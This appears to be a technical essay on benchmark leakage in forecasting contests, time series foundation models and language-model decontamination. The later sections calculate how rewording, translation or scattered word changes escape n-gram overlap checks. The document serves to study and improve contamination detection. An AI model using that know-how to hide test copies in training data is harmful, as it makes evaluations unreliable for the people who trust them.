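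Ingel and colleagues recommend publishing dates in contests like M4, though Makridakis and colleagues later advised against it. In Ingel and colleagues' results, an honest entrant who used the dates to exclude later values would still have scored 0.917 with the strict cutoff, compared with 0.995 without any matching. Publishing the dates would therefore have removed only a minor part of the advantage. To remove the rest, organisers would have needed to find and delete the copies.

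The next contest, M5 in 2020, did give entrants calendar information. According to Bojer and Meldgaard, it combined daily sales from stores in three US states with prices, promotions, days of the week and special events. Entrants also knew the store, department and product category behind each series, so they didn't have to guess which series were related. But the organisers were responding to a different complaint from business forecasters, who had objected that M4 contained too few daily and weekly series and none of the outside information that companies normally have.

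Before M4, the organisers considered using real-time data, which would have ruled out copied test values, but they decided against it. Hyndman published Makridakis's reasons in *M4 Forecasting Competition*. Makridakis wanted to avoid needless complexity and keep the contest open to people who couldn't take part full-time, and he hoped to use real-time data in M5. But M5 also used historical data, up to 1,941 days of sales from ten stores.

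### Copies in other contests

In 2018 the bank Santander ran a Kaggle contest to predict the value of customers' transactions. The training data had 4,459 rows and nearly 5,000 columns, with the names of rows and columns encoded and their order shuffled. *Beating The Best* (Muir, 2019) describes, from an entrant's point of view, what happened when someone worked out what the encoding and shuffling hid. One participant reached an error of 0.70 on a logarithmic scale while hundreds of others were at 1.6 or 1.7. In the original amounts, that participant's typical forecast was off by a factor of about two, and the others' by a factor of about five.

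The rows turned out to be overlapping pieces of the same customers' histories. Once the columns were back in order, neighbouring rows contained the same values, shifted by one or two places. The hidden target was the second of the customer's next two events. Suppose a row lists a customer's events from newest to oldest as 8, 3, 6, and the next two events are 4 and then 7, so the target is 7. Two steps later, the same customer's row begins 7, 4, 8, and its first value is the earlier row's target.

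Muir first looked for rows and columns that shared many values in any order, then tried different shifts by brute force. A correlation search would have failed here because correlation depends on the order of the values, which the host had shuffled. Muir's method added 7,837 rows to the training data, and the model's error fell from 1.306 to 0.518. The host knew about the leak but let the contest continue unchanged.

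Entrants in the 2010 INFORMS contest, one of the two controversies that prompted *Leakage in data mining*, had to predict whether a stock price would rise or fall within the next 60 minutes. They had 609 variables, including stock prices at five-minute intervals. In IEOR Tools' blog post *INFORMS Data Mining Competition leaders used Open Source software* (2010), another entrant reports that most of the leaders used future information to find the right time lag between price movements. This is leakage through a shift in time, but the post does not establish that anyone found a complete copy of the target.

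KDnuggets' *Predicting stock price movements (over 60 minutes)* (2010) reports an overall ranking and a second one for entrants who had not used future information. No entrant is in the top three of both. The M4 organisers had the starting dates, so they could have drawn up a similar second ranking. But if many of those dates are wrong, as the Tartu team suspects, that ranking would have counted copied test values as legitimate forecasts from past data.

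## Transformed copies in the training data of large forecasting models

Developers train a time series foundation model once on a large collection of series from many fields. Users can then forecast their own series without fitting the model to them, a step that traditional methods require. Time series foundation models include Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM, Salesforce's Moirai, and Lag-Llama.

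Developers and benchmark creators collect their data from the same public archives, so a model may already have trained on the test series. M4, for example, supplies 99,974 of the 144,246 test series in GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for large forecasting models. Since M4's training periods contain copies of other series' test values, a developer who trained on those periods would still include some test values even after leaving out all the official ones.

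Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. In direct leakage, the training data contained the test series itself. In indirect leakage, it contained only closely related series from the same period, such as another country's share index. A rescaled copy of a test series is direct leakage, because it contains the same measurements. Data from a second rain gauge in the next town is indirect leakage, because that gauge measured the same storms separately.

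### Which models trained on which data

Meyer and colleagues traced the datasets behind 22 foundation models published up to January 2026. For each model, they recorded whether its developers used a dataset for pretraining, split it by time into training and test parts, or kept all of it for testing. Of the 401 datasets they found, only about 24 (6%) had never been in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data.

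The 6% applies to a comparison of all 22 models. Comparing two models requires only datasets that neither trained on, and there are more of those. But the 6% may be too high, because a dataset that looks unused may be in a model's training data under another name.

Some published comparisons contain overlaps. According to Meyer and colleagues, the FoundTS benchmark's creators unintentionally included three datasets from the pretraining data of models they tested. On these datasets, Meyer and colleagues report that those models' advantage over the best models without leakage was 47% to 184%, compared with 0.3% to 14% on the others. They describe this as a reduction in squared error, but an error can't fall by more than 100%, so the figures probably show how much larger the other models' errors were.

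### Two disguised copies

The Monash repository, a large public archive of time series, contains a dataset called Australian Electricity Demand. Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on it, Moirai was trained on one part and tested on another, and Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it as unseen data. Meyer and colleagues found that another dataset in the repository, Elecdemand, is a part of Australian Electricity Demand with the values divided by 1,000.

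A demand of 5,000 in one dataset is therefore 5 in the other. Comparing the datasets' sizes wouldn't reveal the connection either. Elecdemand is a single series of 17,520 half-hourly values, exactly one year, while Australian Electricity Demand has five series with more than 1.1 million values in total. A developer could remove Australian Electricity Demand from the training data by name and still train on a year of it. A correlation search would find the copy because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

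The second case involves solar power data from the United States, which several groups took from the same provider and processed in different ways:

| Collection | Area | Frequency | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos training data | All states | 5 minutes, hourly | Pretraining |
| Monash repository | Alabama | 10 minutes, weekly | Pretraining of Lag-Llama and TinyTimeMixers |
| GIFT-Eval | Alabama | 10 minutes, hourly, daily, weekly | Testing |

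Like monthly and quarterly versions of a series, the five-minute and ten-minute data would have to be converted to the same frequency before an exact search or a correlation search could match them. GIFT-Eval also took the Alabama data from an intermediate repository, so it names a different source from the one used for Chronos.

The TiRex and Toto developers noticed the overlap and left the solar data out of their models' training data as a precaution. The TiRex developers wrote that it was difficult to verify whether the data in the different repositories was identical. The developers behind another model, Sundial, say they removed overlaps with GIFT-Eval but don't list the datasets they removed.

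Researchers disagree about whether the same data at two frequencies counts as overlap. Some treat the two versions as practically independent. Meyer and colleagues consider them dependent and call it indirect leakage to train on one and test on the other. However, if each ten-minute test value is the sum of two five-minute training values, the model has trained on the test data in finer detail, which seems closer to direct leakage. Training on weekly totals reveals much less about hourly test values.

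Dataset names can also suggest an overlap that doesn't exist. The Monash repository and another collection, GluonTS, both have a dataset of car rides from 2015 and cite the same source, but one contains Lyft rides and the other Uber rides. Meyer and colleagues conclude that researchers have to compare the data itself and allow for changes in scale, frequency and the treatment of missing values.

### Related series from the same period

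A model can learn about a test period without seeing the test series. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the German DAX share index during the stock-market crash of early 2020. When it forecasts the American S&P 500 for the same weeks, it can reproduce the shape of the crash, which no forecaster knew at the time.

They cite a test by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) on public transport in Madrid. Its two models trained on bus, road and train passenger numbers and then forecast the metro's, which neither had seen. One model's training series ended before the metro's test period began, and its mean absolute error was 439. The other model's training series continued to the end of the test period, and its error was 248, or 43% lower. The second model also had more training data, which may explain some of the gain. Nearly all of its training series were closely related to the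 metro series, whereas a foundation model's training data is far more mixed.

Meyer and colleagues therefore tested whether the effect would survive in a more varied collection. They trained two versions of a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most foundation models, on 484 series. Seven were share indices, six from other markets and one, the Dow Jones, from the same market as the S&P 500. The rest were unrelated daily and monthly data. One version used index values from 2015 to 2019 and the other from 2016 to 2020, so both had about the same amount of data. Each then forecast the S&P 500 for 2020, which neither had trained on.

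Over ten runs with different random starting points, the average error up to 1 May 2020 was about 190 for the version trained on the crash and 217 for the other, a difference of 12%. The version trained on the crash did better in eight of the ten runs. For the rest of the year, the average errors were almost equal, at 108.7 and 108.3. Only about 1,600 of the more than 205,000 training values came from the indices in the overlapping period.

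The ten runs all test the same crash in the same index, and they do not show whether the model learned about this particular crash or about crashes in general. The difference matters because learning from past crashes how markets fall is legitimate forecasting. The version without the overlap was trained only on data from 2015 to 2019, which included no fall as large as the one in 2020. Training a third version on an earlier crash, such as that of 2008, would help to separate the two explanations.

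Real training collections contain similar overlaps. The training data for Moirai, Time-MoE, Sundial and Toto includes Melbourne weather from 2010 to 2021 and pedestrian counts from the same city. The test period for the pedestrian counts is the end of April 2020, which the weather data also covers. Rain probably affects how many people walk, so the weather data may give some information about the test values. Meyer and colleagues call this leakage possible in theory but don't measure its effect.

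### Retraining Moirai without the overlapping data

The most direct way to measure leakage is to retrain the model without the leaked data. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) did this with Moirai in *GIFT-Eval*. They put together about 230 billion training values that do not overlap with their benchmark, trained new versions of Moirai on them, and compared these versions with the originals.

Their error measure is the mean absolute percentage error, divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast, so a value below 1 is better than the naive forecast. These are some of the results:

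| Dataset and horizon | Size of Moirai | Original, with leakage | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop Seattle, 5-minute, medium | Small | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Loop Seattle, 5-minute, medium | Large | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| M_DENSE, hourly, long | Base | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| M_DENSE, hourly, long | Large | 0.49 | 1.69 |
| M_DENSE, daily, short | Base | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| SZ-Taxi, 15-minute, medium | Large | 0.71 | 0.60 |

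Aksu and colleagues conclude that leakage improves the scores in most cases, and more so at longer horizons. Meyer and colleagues averaged the results and found that the original model's error was lower by 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long. The advantage was 4 points for the small model, 13 for the base model and 34 for the large one.

These averages cover only the four datasets with results for all three horizons. They leave out the daily M_DENSE data, on which the original did worse at every size. Aksu and colleagues' table also repeats some of the hourly M_DENSE results under Loop Seattle, apparently by mistake. Without the repeated values, the averages for medium and long horizons would be 17 and 30 points, so the mistake matters little. More importantly, over 40% of the remaining long-horizon advantage comes from the large model on hourly M_DENSE data,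 where the retrained large model had an error of 1.69, compared with 0.61 for the retrained base model. Part of the apparent effect of leakage may therefore come from one retrained model happening to do badly on one dataset.

It is also unclear which part of the data had leaked. GIFT-Eval uses the last 10% of each series for testing. Meyer and colleagues write that the original Moirai had seen the test data, but Aksu and colleagues describe leakage "from training sets", which suggests the earlier 90%. In that case, the original model had been trained on earlier data from the same sensors but not on the test values. The leaderboard now separates models with leakage from those without, and Salesforce advertised Moirai 2.0 as the most accurate of those without, measured by MASE.

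### Rain gauges in the Chronos training files

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared a released model's forecasts for series in its training files with its forecasts for similar series outside them. They used daily rainfall records from an American national archive. The Chronos training files contain records from one group of the archive's gauges but, as far as the list of datasets shows, not from the others.

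The researchers cut 300 windows of 576 days, all from 2010 to 2014, from the records of the gauges in the training files. The model received the first 512 days of each window and had to forecast the other 64. The researchers then checked whether the windows were in the files. A search for the archive's numbers would have missed them, because the archive gives rainfall in tenths of a millimetre and the Chronos files give it in hundredths of an inch. Half an inch of rain is 127 in the archive and 50 in the files. After conversion, 299 of the 300 windows matched on all 576 days. The researchers dropped the remaining window because the files lacked one of its days.

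The change of units hides the copy from a search for exact numbers, but it makes no difference to Chronos, which trains on series divided by their mean. The division removes any multiplier, so the example series 12, 15, 11 and its copy 120, 150, 110 both become 0.95, 1.18, 0.87. For the same reason, Elecdemand would match a stretch of Australian Electricity Demand after scaling. Dividing by the mean would not remove an added constant.

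For comparison, the team took 300 windows from other gauges over the same years. Half of these gauges were within 39 km of a gauge in the training files. The two sets of gauges had recorded many of the same storms, and the median correlation with the closest match among the five nearest gauges in the files was 0.63. The comparison therefore measures only what the model gained from a gauge's own record, beyond what it could have learned from neighbouring gauges.

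MASE was almost useless here. About 73% of the days were dry, so Chronos's median forecast was nearly always zero, and its smallest and largest versions had almost the same score. Yang and colleagues instead used the loss that Chronos minimises in training. The model turns each value into one of a fixed set of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible token. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the values that occurred.

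The version of Chronos with 46 million parameters had a higher loss on the gauges in the Chronos files (139.7) than on the other gauges (134.7). If training on a gauge's record had helped, the loss on these gauges would have been lower. The other three versions of Chronos also had a higher loss on them, as did five versions of Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama, whose published training data does not list these gauges. Rainfall at these gauges therefore seems harder to forecast, whether or not a model has trained on it.

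This difference could hide a small benefit from training, so Yang and colleagues calculated how large it could be. They adjusted for the amount of rain in the forecast period relative to the usual daily change. For the 46-million version, the 95% interval for the remaining difference ran from 6.5 below the other gauges to 12.9 above. The lower end, which is 4.8% of the average loss, sets the limit on the benefit. Across the four versions of Chronos, this limit was 4.8% to 5.2%, or 5.2% to 5.7% when the calculation allowed for nearby gauges recording the same weather. A separate comparison with the models that had not trained on the gauges gave a limit of 5.8%.

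The 5 to 6% is therefore the largest advantage consistent with the data, not an estimate of the actual advantage. An advantage of 4.8% would mean that the model gave the observed values about 10% more probability on average. The study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more.

The researchers also did not choose at random which gauges went into the training files, so those gauges may differ from the others in ways that neither the adjustment nor the comparison with other models captures. The limit applies only to one family of models and to daily rainfall. The researchers looked for other data to repeat the test on, but could not reproduce the training version of a well-known electricity dataset from its raw source.

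### How many copies a model needs to see

The way Chronos samples its training data may explain why any advantage is so small. The training program cuts random stretches from the series and often mixes several series. Yang and colleagues estimate that it showed the model each day of these rainfall records about 1.2 times unmixed and about six times in mixtures. The chance that it showed one particular 576-day window exactly was about 1 in 550.

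To find out how much exposure would make a difference, the team planted copies of rainfall windows in a small set of training data and continued training six models on it. None of these windows came from the gauges in the first study. There were 180 original windows, and each appeared in one of three forms:

- **Exact copies** repeat the window unchanged.
- **Near-duplicates** have a correlation of 0.99 with the original. Each adds a scrambled version of the window at about 14% of the original's strength, which is also the most noise that a correlation cutoff of 0.99 allows.
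- **Blends** mix the original with another window, with the original contributing 30% to 70%. Chronos's own training program makes similar mixtures.

A correlation search would miss the blends. If the two windows are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between a blend and the original is between 0.39 and 0.92.

Each window had between 1 and 32 copies, and the models went through the data ten times, so they saw each window's copies between 10 and 320 times in total. Training on rainfall improved the forecasts for all rainfall windows, so the researchers also measured the improvement on 400 windows that they had not planted. They counted a form as detectable if at least four of its ten windows improved more than 95% of those 400, or if the ten improved significantly more on average. The table gives the smallest number of exposures at which this happened:

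| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | Never | Never |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 | Never | Never |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | Never | Only at 10 |
| Moirai, small | Never | Never | Never |

TimesFM responded to all three forms. In a second run with measurements after every pass, exact copies had a measurable effect on the smaller TimesFM after 9 exposures and on the larger Chronos after 8, but on neither after a single exposure. In that run, TimesFM responded after fewer exposures to near-duplicates than to blends, the reverse of the order in the table. The exact thresholds are uncertain because each test used only ten windows. Lag-Llama's one response to blends was probably due to chance, since it did not recur with more exposures.

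Chronos showed clear learning only from exact copies, although a more sensitive measure showed a weak effect of blends after 320 exposures. Yang and colleagues suggest that TimesFM learns from altered copies because its training loss is lower when forecasts are numerically closer to the true values. Chronos's loss depends only on the probability of the exact token, regardless of how close other tokens are in value, so it may learn the wrong tokens from a slightly noisy copy. The researchers have not tested this explanation.

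They checked Moirai further by training it ten times faster and by scoring it with TimesFM's loss, but still found no effect of exact copies. They could test only the small version because the large one did not train stably at any speed they tried.

The team also tried one signal from *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which checks whether a dataset was in a model's training data by briefly training the model on that dataset. A model that has memorised the data should need smaller changes to its weights. Chronos needed less than half as much change on the exact copies planted most often as on new windows. It needed no less change on the gauges in its original training files than on other gauges, which supports the view that it had not memorised the rainfall records. But *TSFMAudit* combines several signals, so testing one of them reveals little about how well the full method works.

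The planted copies made up 19% of the training data, a far larger share than in a real collection, and they came last in training, so no later data could overwrite what the models had learned from them. Both conditions make memorising easier, so models may need more exposures to memorise a copy in ordinary pretraining. However, larger models usually memorise more readily, and the largest in this experiment had only 709 million parameters.

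Disguised copies can increase a model's exposure to a series. If a collection contains the same series under three names and at three scales, a model that removes the scale is in effect trained on it three times as often. In the second run, the larger Chronos learned from eight copies in a single pass, but not from one copy in ten passes. Extra copies may therefore matter more than repeated passes, but the comparison is only suggestive because it involved different windows at different stages of training. Yang and colleagues did not plant any rescaled or resampled copies.

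### Why the results differ

The two studies of Moirai seem to contradict each other. Leakage greatly improved its scores in GIFT-Eval, but the model learned nothing from exact copies in the planting experiment. Model size explains part of the difference. The small Moirai gained only 4 points on average in GIFT-Eval, and the planting experiment tested only that version. Nobody has yet planted copies in the training data of the large version, which gained 34 points.

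The studies also measured different benefits. Aksu and colleagues removed whole datasets. Their original model could have benefited from the earlier values of the test series, neighbouring sensors in the same weeks, and general experience with that kind of data. Yang and colleagues compared gauges in the same network and years, so most of the benefit from neighbours and general experience cancels out. The Madrid and stock-market tests measured only the benefit from related series. An upper limit of 5 to 6% on the gain from a gauge's own record is therefore compatible with a gain of 12% or 43% from related series, even without considering the different error measures.

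It is debatable whether general experience should count as leakage, because pretraining is meant to teach models how rainfall or traffic usually behaves. That experience can still affect how models rank. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found signs that it gives models an advantage even on test data from after their release (*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*).

The number of times a model was trained on the data also matters. Chronos was trained on each day of the rainfall records about once in unmixed form, while TimesFM was trained on its data several times over. TimesFM also needed the fewest exposures in one of the planting runs and learned from altered copies, so the small effect in Chronos is weak evidence that leakage is harmless in TimesFM. Yang and colleagues also warn against generalising from Chronos because, in language models, even a single copy of a test set in the training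 data has a measurable effect.

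## How text overlap checks work and which changes defeat them

Developers of language models usually look for test questions in their training data by searching for shared wording. These verbatim-overlap checks are like searching a collection of series for the exact numbers 12, 15, 11. They may miss a question if just a few of its words have been changed.

### The steps of a check

Most checks compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model splits text into. The 15-word question about pencils in the first section contains three 13-grams, one starting at each of its first three words.

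A typical check goes through these steps:

1. Normalise the test questions and the training text, for example by converting both to lower case and removing punctuation.
2. Split both into words or tokens.
3. Store every n-gram of the test questions in an index.
4. Go through the training text and look up its n-grams in the index.
5. Decide whether the matches are enough to count as a copy.
6. Remove either the training document or the test question.

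Small choices in these steps affect which copies a check finds. The check in *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, removes common words such as "the" and "of" before it forms 13-grams. Replacing "the" with "a" then doesn't affect the result, but each 13-gram covers a longer stretch of the original text. If half of a 50-word question consists of such words, 25 words remain, and changing the middle one leaves no matching 13-grams.

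In step 5, the strictest rule counts a single shared n-gram as a copy. Other rules require matches to cover a certain share of the text, or calculate a score. In step 6, a developer can delete the document before training, which is called decontamination. After training, the only option is to leave the question out of the test.

### The GPT-3 and GPT-4 rules

When OpenAI checked GPT-3 for contamination in 2020, it counted a single shared 13-gram as a match. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the GPT-4 check, which looked for a shared string of 50 characters.

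The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the newer rule. OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols, then searched the pretraining data for three random 50-character strings from each test question, or for the whole question if it was shorter than 50 characters. A single match flagged the question, and OpenAI recalculated the score without the flagged questions.

The report acknowledges that a small difference between the two texts can hide a copy. It concludes that contamination had very little effect on the exam results, but that conclusion covers only the copies the search could find. OpenAI did not check the much smaller dataset it used for later training with human feedback, because it considered matches there unlikely.

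### How many changes remove every match

A 50-word question contains 38 overlapping 13-grams (50 − 13 + 1). Changing one word alters up to 13 of them. Changing words 13, 26 and 39 alters all 38, because no unchanged run is then longer than 12 words. Two changes are never enough, since they leave 48 words in at most three runs, at least one of which has 16 words or more.

Someone who rewords a question without knowing about the check won't place the changes so efficiently. Suppose instead that each word changes independently with the same probability:

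| Chance that a word changes | 13-grams left, on average | Chance that at least one 13-gram is left | 8-grams left, on average | Chance that at least one 8-gram is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 87% | 18.5 | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 41% | 7.2 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 11% | 2.5 | 60% |

The average number of surviving 13-grams overstates how often the check catches a copy. If each word has a 0.2 probability of being changed, about two 13-grams survive on average, but none survives in 59% of cases. Surviving 13-grams tend to occur together, because a run of 15 unchanged words contains three of them.

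Real rewording can be more thorough. Yang and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. In the original, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each, so she earns 18 dollars a day. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs, Janet "consumes" three, and the last question has a different structure, but the answer is the same.

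The original has 52 words and 40 13-grams, none of which appears in the reworded version. The longest runs the two versions share are four words long ("muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market"), so even a search for five-word runs would find no match.

The GPT-4 rule would miss this copy too. Without spaces and symbols, the longest shared string, "muffinsforherfriends", has 20 characters. The rule usually catches a copy with a single typing error. The original question has 221 characters and therefore 172 possible 50-character strings. A changed character near the middle affects 50 of these strings, and the chance that all three random strings contain it is about 2.5%. Four well-placed changes affect all 172 strings, so the rule would miss the copy.

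Yang and colleagues had a language model reword each question, and they asked for another version if a check still found a match. Their examples show that a copy can keep the whole problem and escape the check. Because the examples were designed to escape it, they don't show how often ordinary rewording has the same effect.

A 13-gram check can miss even an exact copy of a short question. MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" This question has only nine words and therefore no 13-grams, so the check needs a separate rule for short questions to catch a copy.

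### Checks in 2025 and 2026

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists the decontamination methods that developers disclosed for nine models. All the methods they named compare wording. According to this list, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes exact matching, substring matching and 20-grams, while DeepSeek used 10-grams for DeepSeek-R1. Google mentions a semantic check for Gemini 2.5 but doesn't explain how it works. The paper adds that newer releases either don't mention decontamination or refer readers to older reports.

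Developers of smaller and more open models have also chosen very different lengths. *MeditronFO* (2026), which covers medical models, uses 8-grams to find possible matches. *Light-R1* (2025), which covers models for mathematical reasoning, uses 32-grams and a second check that ignores digits. The length makes a large difference to how easily a copy escapes:

| Length of n-gram | Example | n-grams in a 50-word question | Fewest changes that remove them all |
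|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | *MeditronFO* | 43 | 6 |
| 10 | DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 5 |
| 13 | GPT-3, *MixtureVitae* | 38 | 3 |
| 20 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | 2 |
| 32 | *Light-R1* | 19 | 1 |

The numbers are approximate for checks that count tokens, since 50 words usually make more than 50 tokens. They also apply only if one shared n-gram is enough for a match. *MeditronFO* has a second stage, which aligns the tokens of the two texts to discard accidental overlaps. Its developers write that the method still catches lightly paraphrased copies. This is plausible for light changes, but a copy reaches the second stage only if it shares an 8-gram with the question, and the reworded question about Janet's ducks probably wouldn't share one.

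*Olmo 3* (2025) describes decon, a more elaborate tool that the Allen Institute for AI published with its open model of the same name. Decon looks up n-grams at regular intervals in each training document. When one matches a benchmark question, decon moves outwards in both directions, collecting further matches until it has counted 11 misses. It then scores the overlap, giving rare n-grams more weight, and removes the whole document if the score is high enough.

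The allowance for misses lets decon continue past an edit. Each changed word causes a miss in every n-gram that contains it. With 5-grams, two isolated changes cause ten misses, so decon can continue past both but stops at the third. This helps with a common kind of copy that the Olmo team found in its data, in which a template contains the exact question and answer from a benchmark with other text between them.

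Looking up n-grams only at intervals saves time but can miss short matches. If the tool looks up 5-grams that lie end to end, a shared run must be at least nine tokens long to guarantee that it contains one. This matters little for an exact copy of a long question, but more for a heavily edited copy.

Faults in the program can also let exact copies through. The first version of decon failed to remove copies of SQuAD v2, a reading test, because of an error in preparing the data. It also mishandled DROP, whose short questions refer to long passages. The team then changed decon to compare questions, answers and passages separately.

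The Olmo team ran decon only on the data for the later stages of training, because earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, these stages used about 150 billion tokens, or 2.5% of the total, so even exact copies could remain in the other 97.5%.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, whose developers ran a modified version of decon on all the training data. They raised the n-gram length for questions from the tool's default of 5 tokens to 8. (Spiesberger and colleagues list 13 for Olmo 3, so the Olmo team may not have used the default.) If the limit of 11 misses stayed the same, the longer n-grams make the tool less tolerant of edits, because one changed word now causes eight misses and a second changed word ends the comparison.

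The developers removed every document with a score of 0.85 or higher. In the datasets they had finished processing, they removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches, and about 87% of the matches scored at least 0.95. They describe contamination as rare in all their data, affecting at most 0.026% of documents in any dataset. However, they state that the check will not find paraphrased or translated questions, so these rates cover only nearly exact copies. The check found no matches for two hard benchmarks, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, but the training data could still contain other versions of their questions.

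The K2-Horizon developers searched the training data for questions from 208 benchmarks but removed copies only for the 18 whose results they report. Tests of the models on any of the other 190 may therefore include questions that are in the training data, even in their original wording.

In *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), decon flagged 243 of about 62 million web documents, and Gowtham and colleagues conclude that their training data was free of contamination. But the search could find only exact and nearly exact matches, so it doesn't rule out reworded copies. Their selection of documents may even favour such copies, because one of the two classifiers that choose the documents learned to pick out text close in meaning to the training questions of the same nine benchmarks.

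Other developers are more cautious. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which covers models for industrial purchasing, concedes that filtering by wording can't fully remove paraphrased questions. Its developers had also used their models' errors on the main benchmark to decide what training data to add. For both reasons, they present the benchmark as a development tool, not a strictly blind test.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) also write in *Beyond Rephrasing* that their 13-gram check does not rule out paraphrased copies. The risk is real because they used language models to write 686,000 textbooks from existing documents. The check flagged 12,825 of those source documents for overlaps with their benchmarks, but only 579 of the books. These counts are not directly comparable, since a book draws on many documents and a document may contribute to many books or to none. Still, a model that writes a textbook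 from a page containing a test question may well reword the question, and the check could then miss it.

### False positives

Relaxing a check to find more reworded copies also produces more false matches. Multiple-choice questions are a common cause. Yang and colleagues show two algebra questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Each asks which of two different statements about mathematical groups are true, but both have the same four options: "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True".

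Counting their letters, the answer options form an identical run of 12 words in both questions. A 10-gram check therefore wrongly flags the questions as copies. A 13-gram check does not, unless the word "Answer" follows the options in both questions and extends the run to 13 words.

Leaving out the options prevents this error but can cause false positives, because two questions may share a long introduction and differ only in what they ask. OpenAI left out the answers in its GPT-4 check, and in some cases the options as well, and acknowledges that this may have increased false positives.

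A benchmark and a training document can also quote the same source. The documentation for decon gives the example of a question about when the Eiffel Tower was built, with a short passage that contains the answer. A web page with the same passage isn't necessarily a copy of the test, so the tool treats a match with the passage as weak evidence and relies mainly on the question. For multiple-choice questions, it compares the full answers instead of the letters A to D.

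Developers also make exceptions for common phrases. The check in Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) combines 13-grams with 7-grams and tries to ignore 13-grams that are common in Wikipedia and the training data. *MixtureVitae* filters out exam instructions and other standard wording. It also removes from its index any 13-gram that occurs in the benchmark's own training questions. As a result, a test question repeated word for word among those training questions can no longer produce a match.

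Most of the examples that an overlap check removes from multilingual data can be false positives. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the check removed 60,367 of 346,751 examples (17.4%) from one multilingual dataset, and the developers attribute most of these removals to false positives. It removed only 47 of 219,223 examples from another multilingual dataset. The removal rate alone therefore doesn't show how contaminated a dataset is.

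A false positive wastes more data when the developer deletes more text for each match. Tao and colleagues removed a whole book for a single shared 13-gram. The 579 books they removed contained 22.9 million tokens, or about 40,000 each. This was less than 0.1% of their data, but a developer with a small specialised dataset might lose too much text this way.

### How the changes to time series compare with changes to text

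The four ways of copying a time series have rough equivalents in text. A joined block corresponds to a test question inside a longer document. A check that flags any shared n-gram finds the question wherever it is, but one that requires 80% of the document to match would miss it. Tao and colleagues' textbooks have a median length of 44,200 tokens, so a 50-word question makes up only about 0.15% of a typical one. Measuring how much of the question appears in the document solves this problem.

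Rules based on the share of a document that matches make more sense for short training examples. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a rule that flags an example if more than 50% of its tokens are in matching 8-grams. Such a rule can still catch copies with some rewording. If each token in a long text has a 10% chance of being changed, about 73% of the tokens are still in unchanged runs of eight or more, so the rule would usually flag the copy. With a 20% chance, the share falls to 40%, and the rule would usually miss it.

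Rewording a question is like adding noise to a series, with two differences. Rewording replaces some words and leaves others intact, so an exact search can still find a match, whereas noise leaves no exact run of values. A reworded question can also keep exactly the same answer, as with Janet's 18 dollars, so it can be more useful than a noisy copy of a series.

Many benchmarks come with training questions, and a test question can be a near-copy of one of them, much like a repeated pattern within a series. The MATH question about multiples of 11 has a counterpart among the training questions, which asks for the number of positive three-digit numbers divisible by 11. The answer to both is 81, but the longest run of words they share is "how many". As with repeated patterns in a series, it is debatable whether using this repetition is cheating, because the benchmark's creators supplied the training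 questions for practice.

The equivalent of a scale shift is a consistent change to the whole question, such as translating it, renaming the people in it or changing its numbers. Translation is the most damaging of these for a search by wording, because often only names and numerals stay the same. It also happens without any intention to hide a copy. Spiesberger and colleagues found a Chinese version of a task from the programming benchmark MBPP in a sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The task is to write a function that sorts a dictionary by value, and in the web text the instruction is followed by a short program that does it.

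Developers can search for a translation if they have a copy to index. The K2-Horizon developers indexed versions of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, in several programming languages and found 1,144 matches for the JavaScript version alone. But they can't index every possible translation. Their training data includes question-and-answer pairs that others had generated from English web pages and translated into nine languages. If any of those pages contained a test question, the check would not find the translated copy.

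A text check can ignore numbers, just as correlation ignores the scale of a series. The second check in *Light-R1* removes all digits and then looks for exact matches, so it finds questions that differ only in their digits. It would still miss a copy of Janet's question in which she eats five eggs instead of three, because the original spells out "three". Another drawback is that it matches "What is 12 + 7?" with every other addition problem of the same form, much as correlation matches all steadily rising lines.

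Often the names, sentence order and numbers all change at once. In a GSM8K test question that Yang and colleagues discuss, Emil is 19. When he turns 24, he will be half as old as his father and twice as old as his brother. The answer is the sum of the father's and brother's present ages. A GSM8K training question has the same structure, but Diane is 16, the later age is 30, and the other two people are Alex and Allison.

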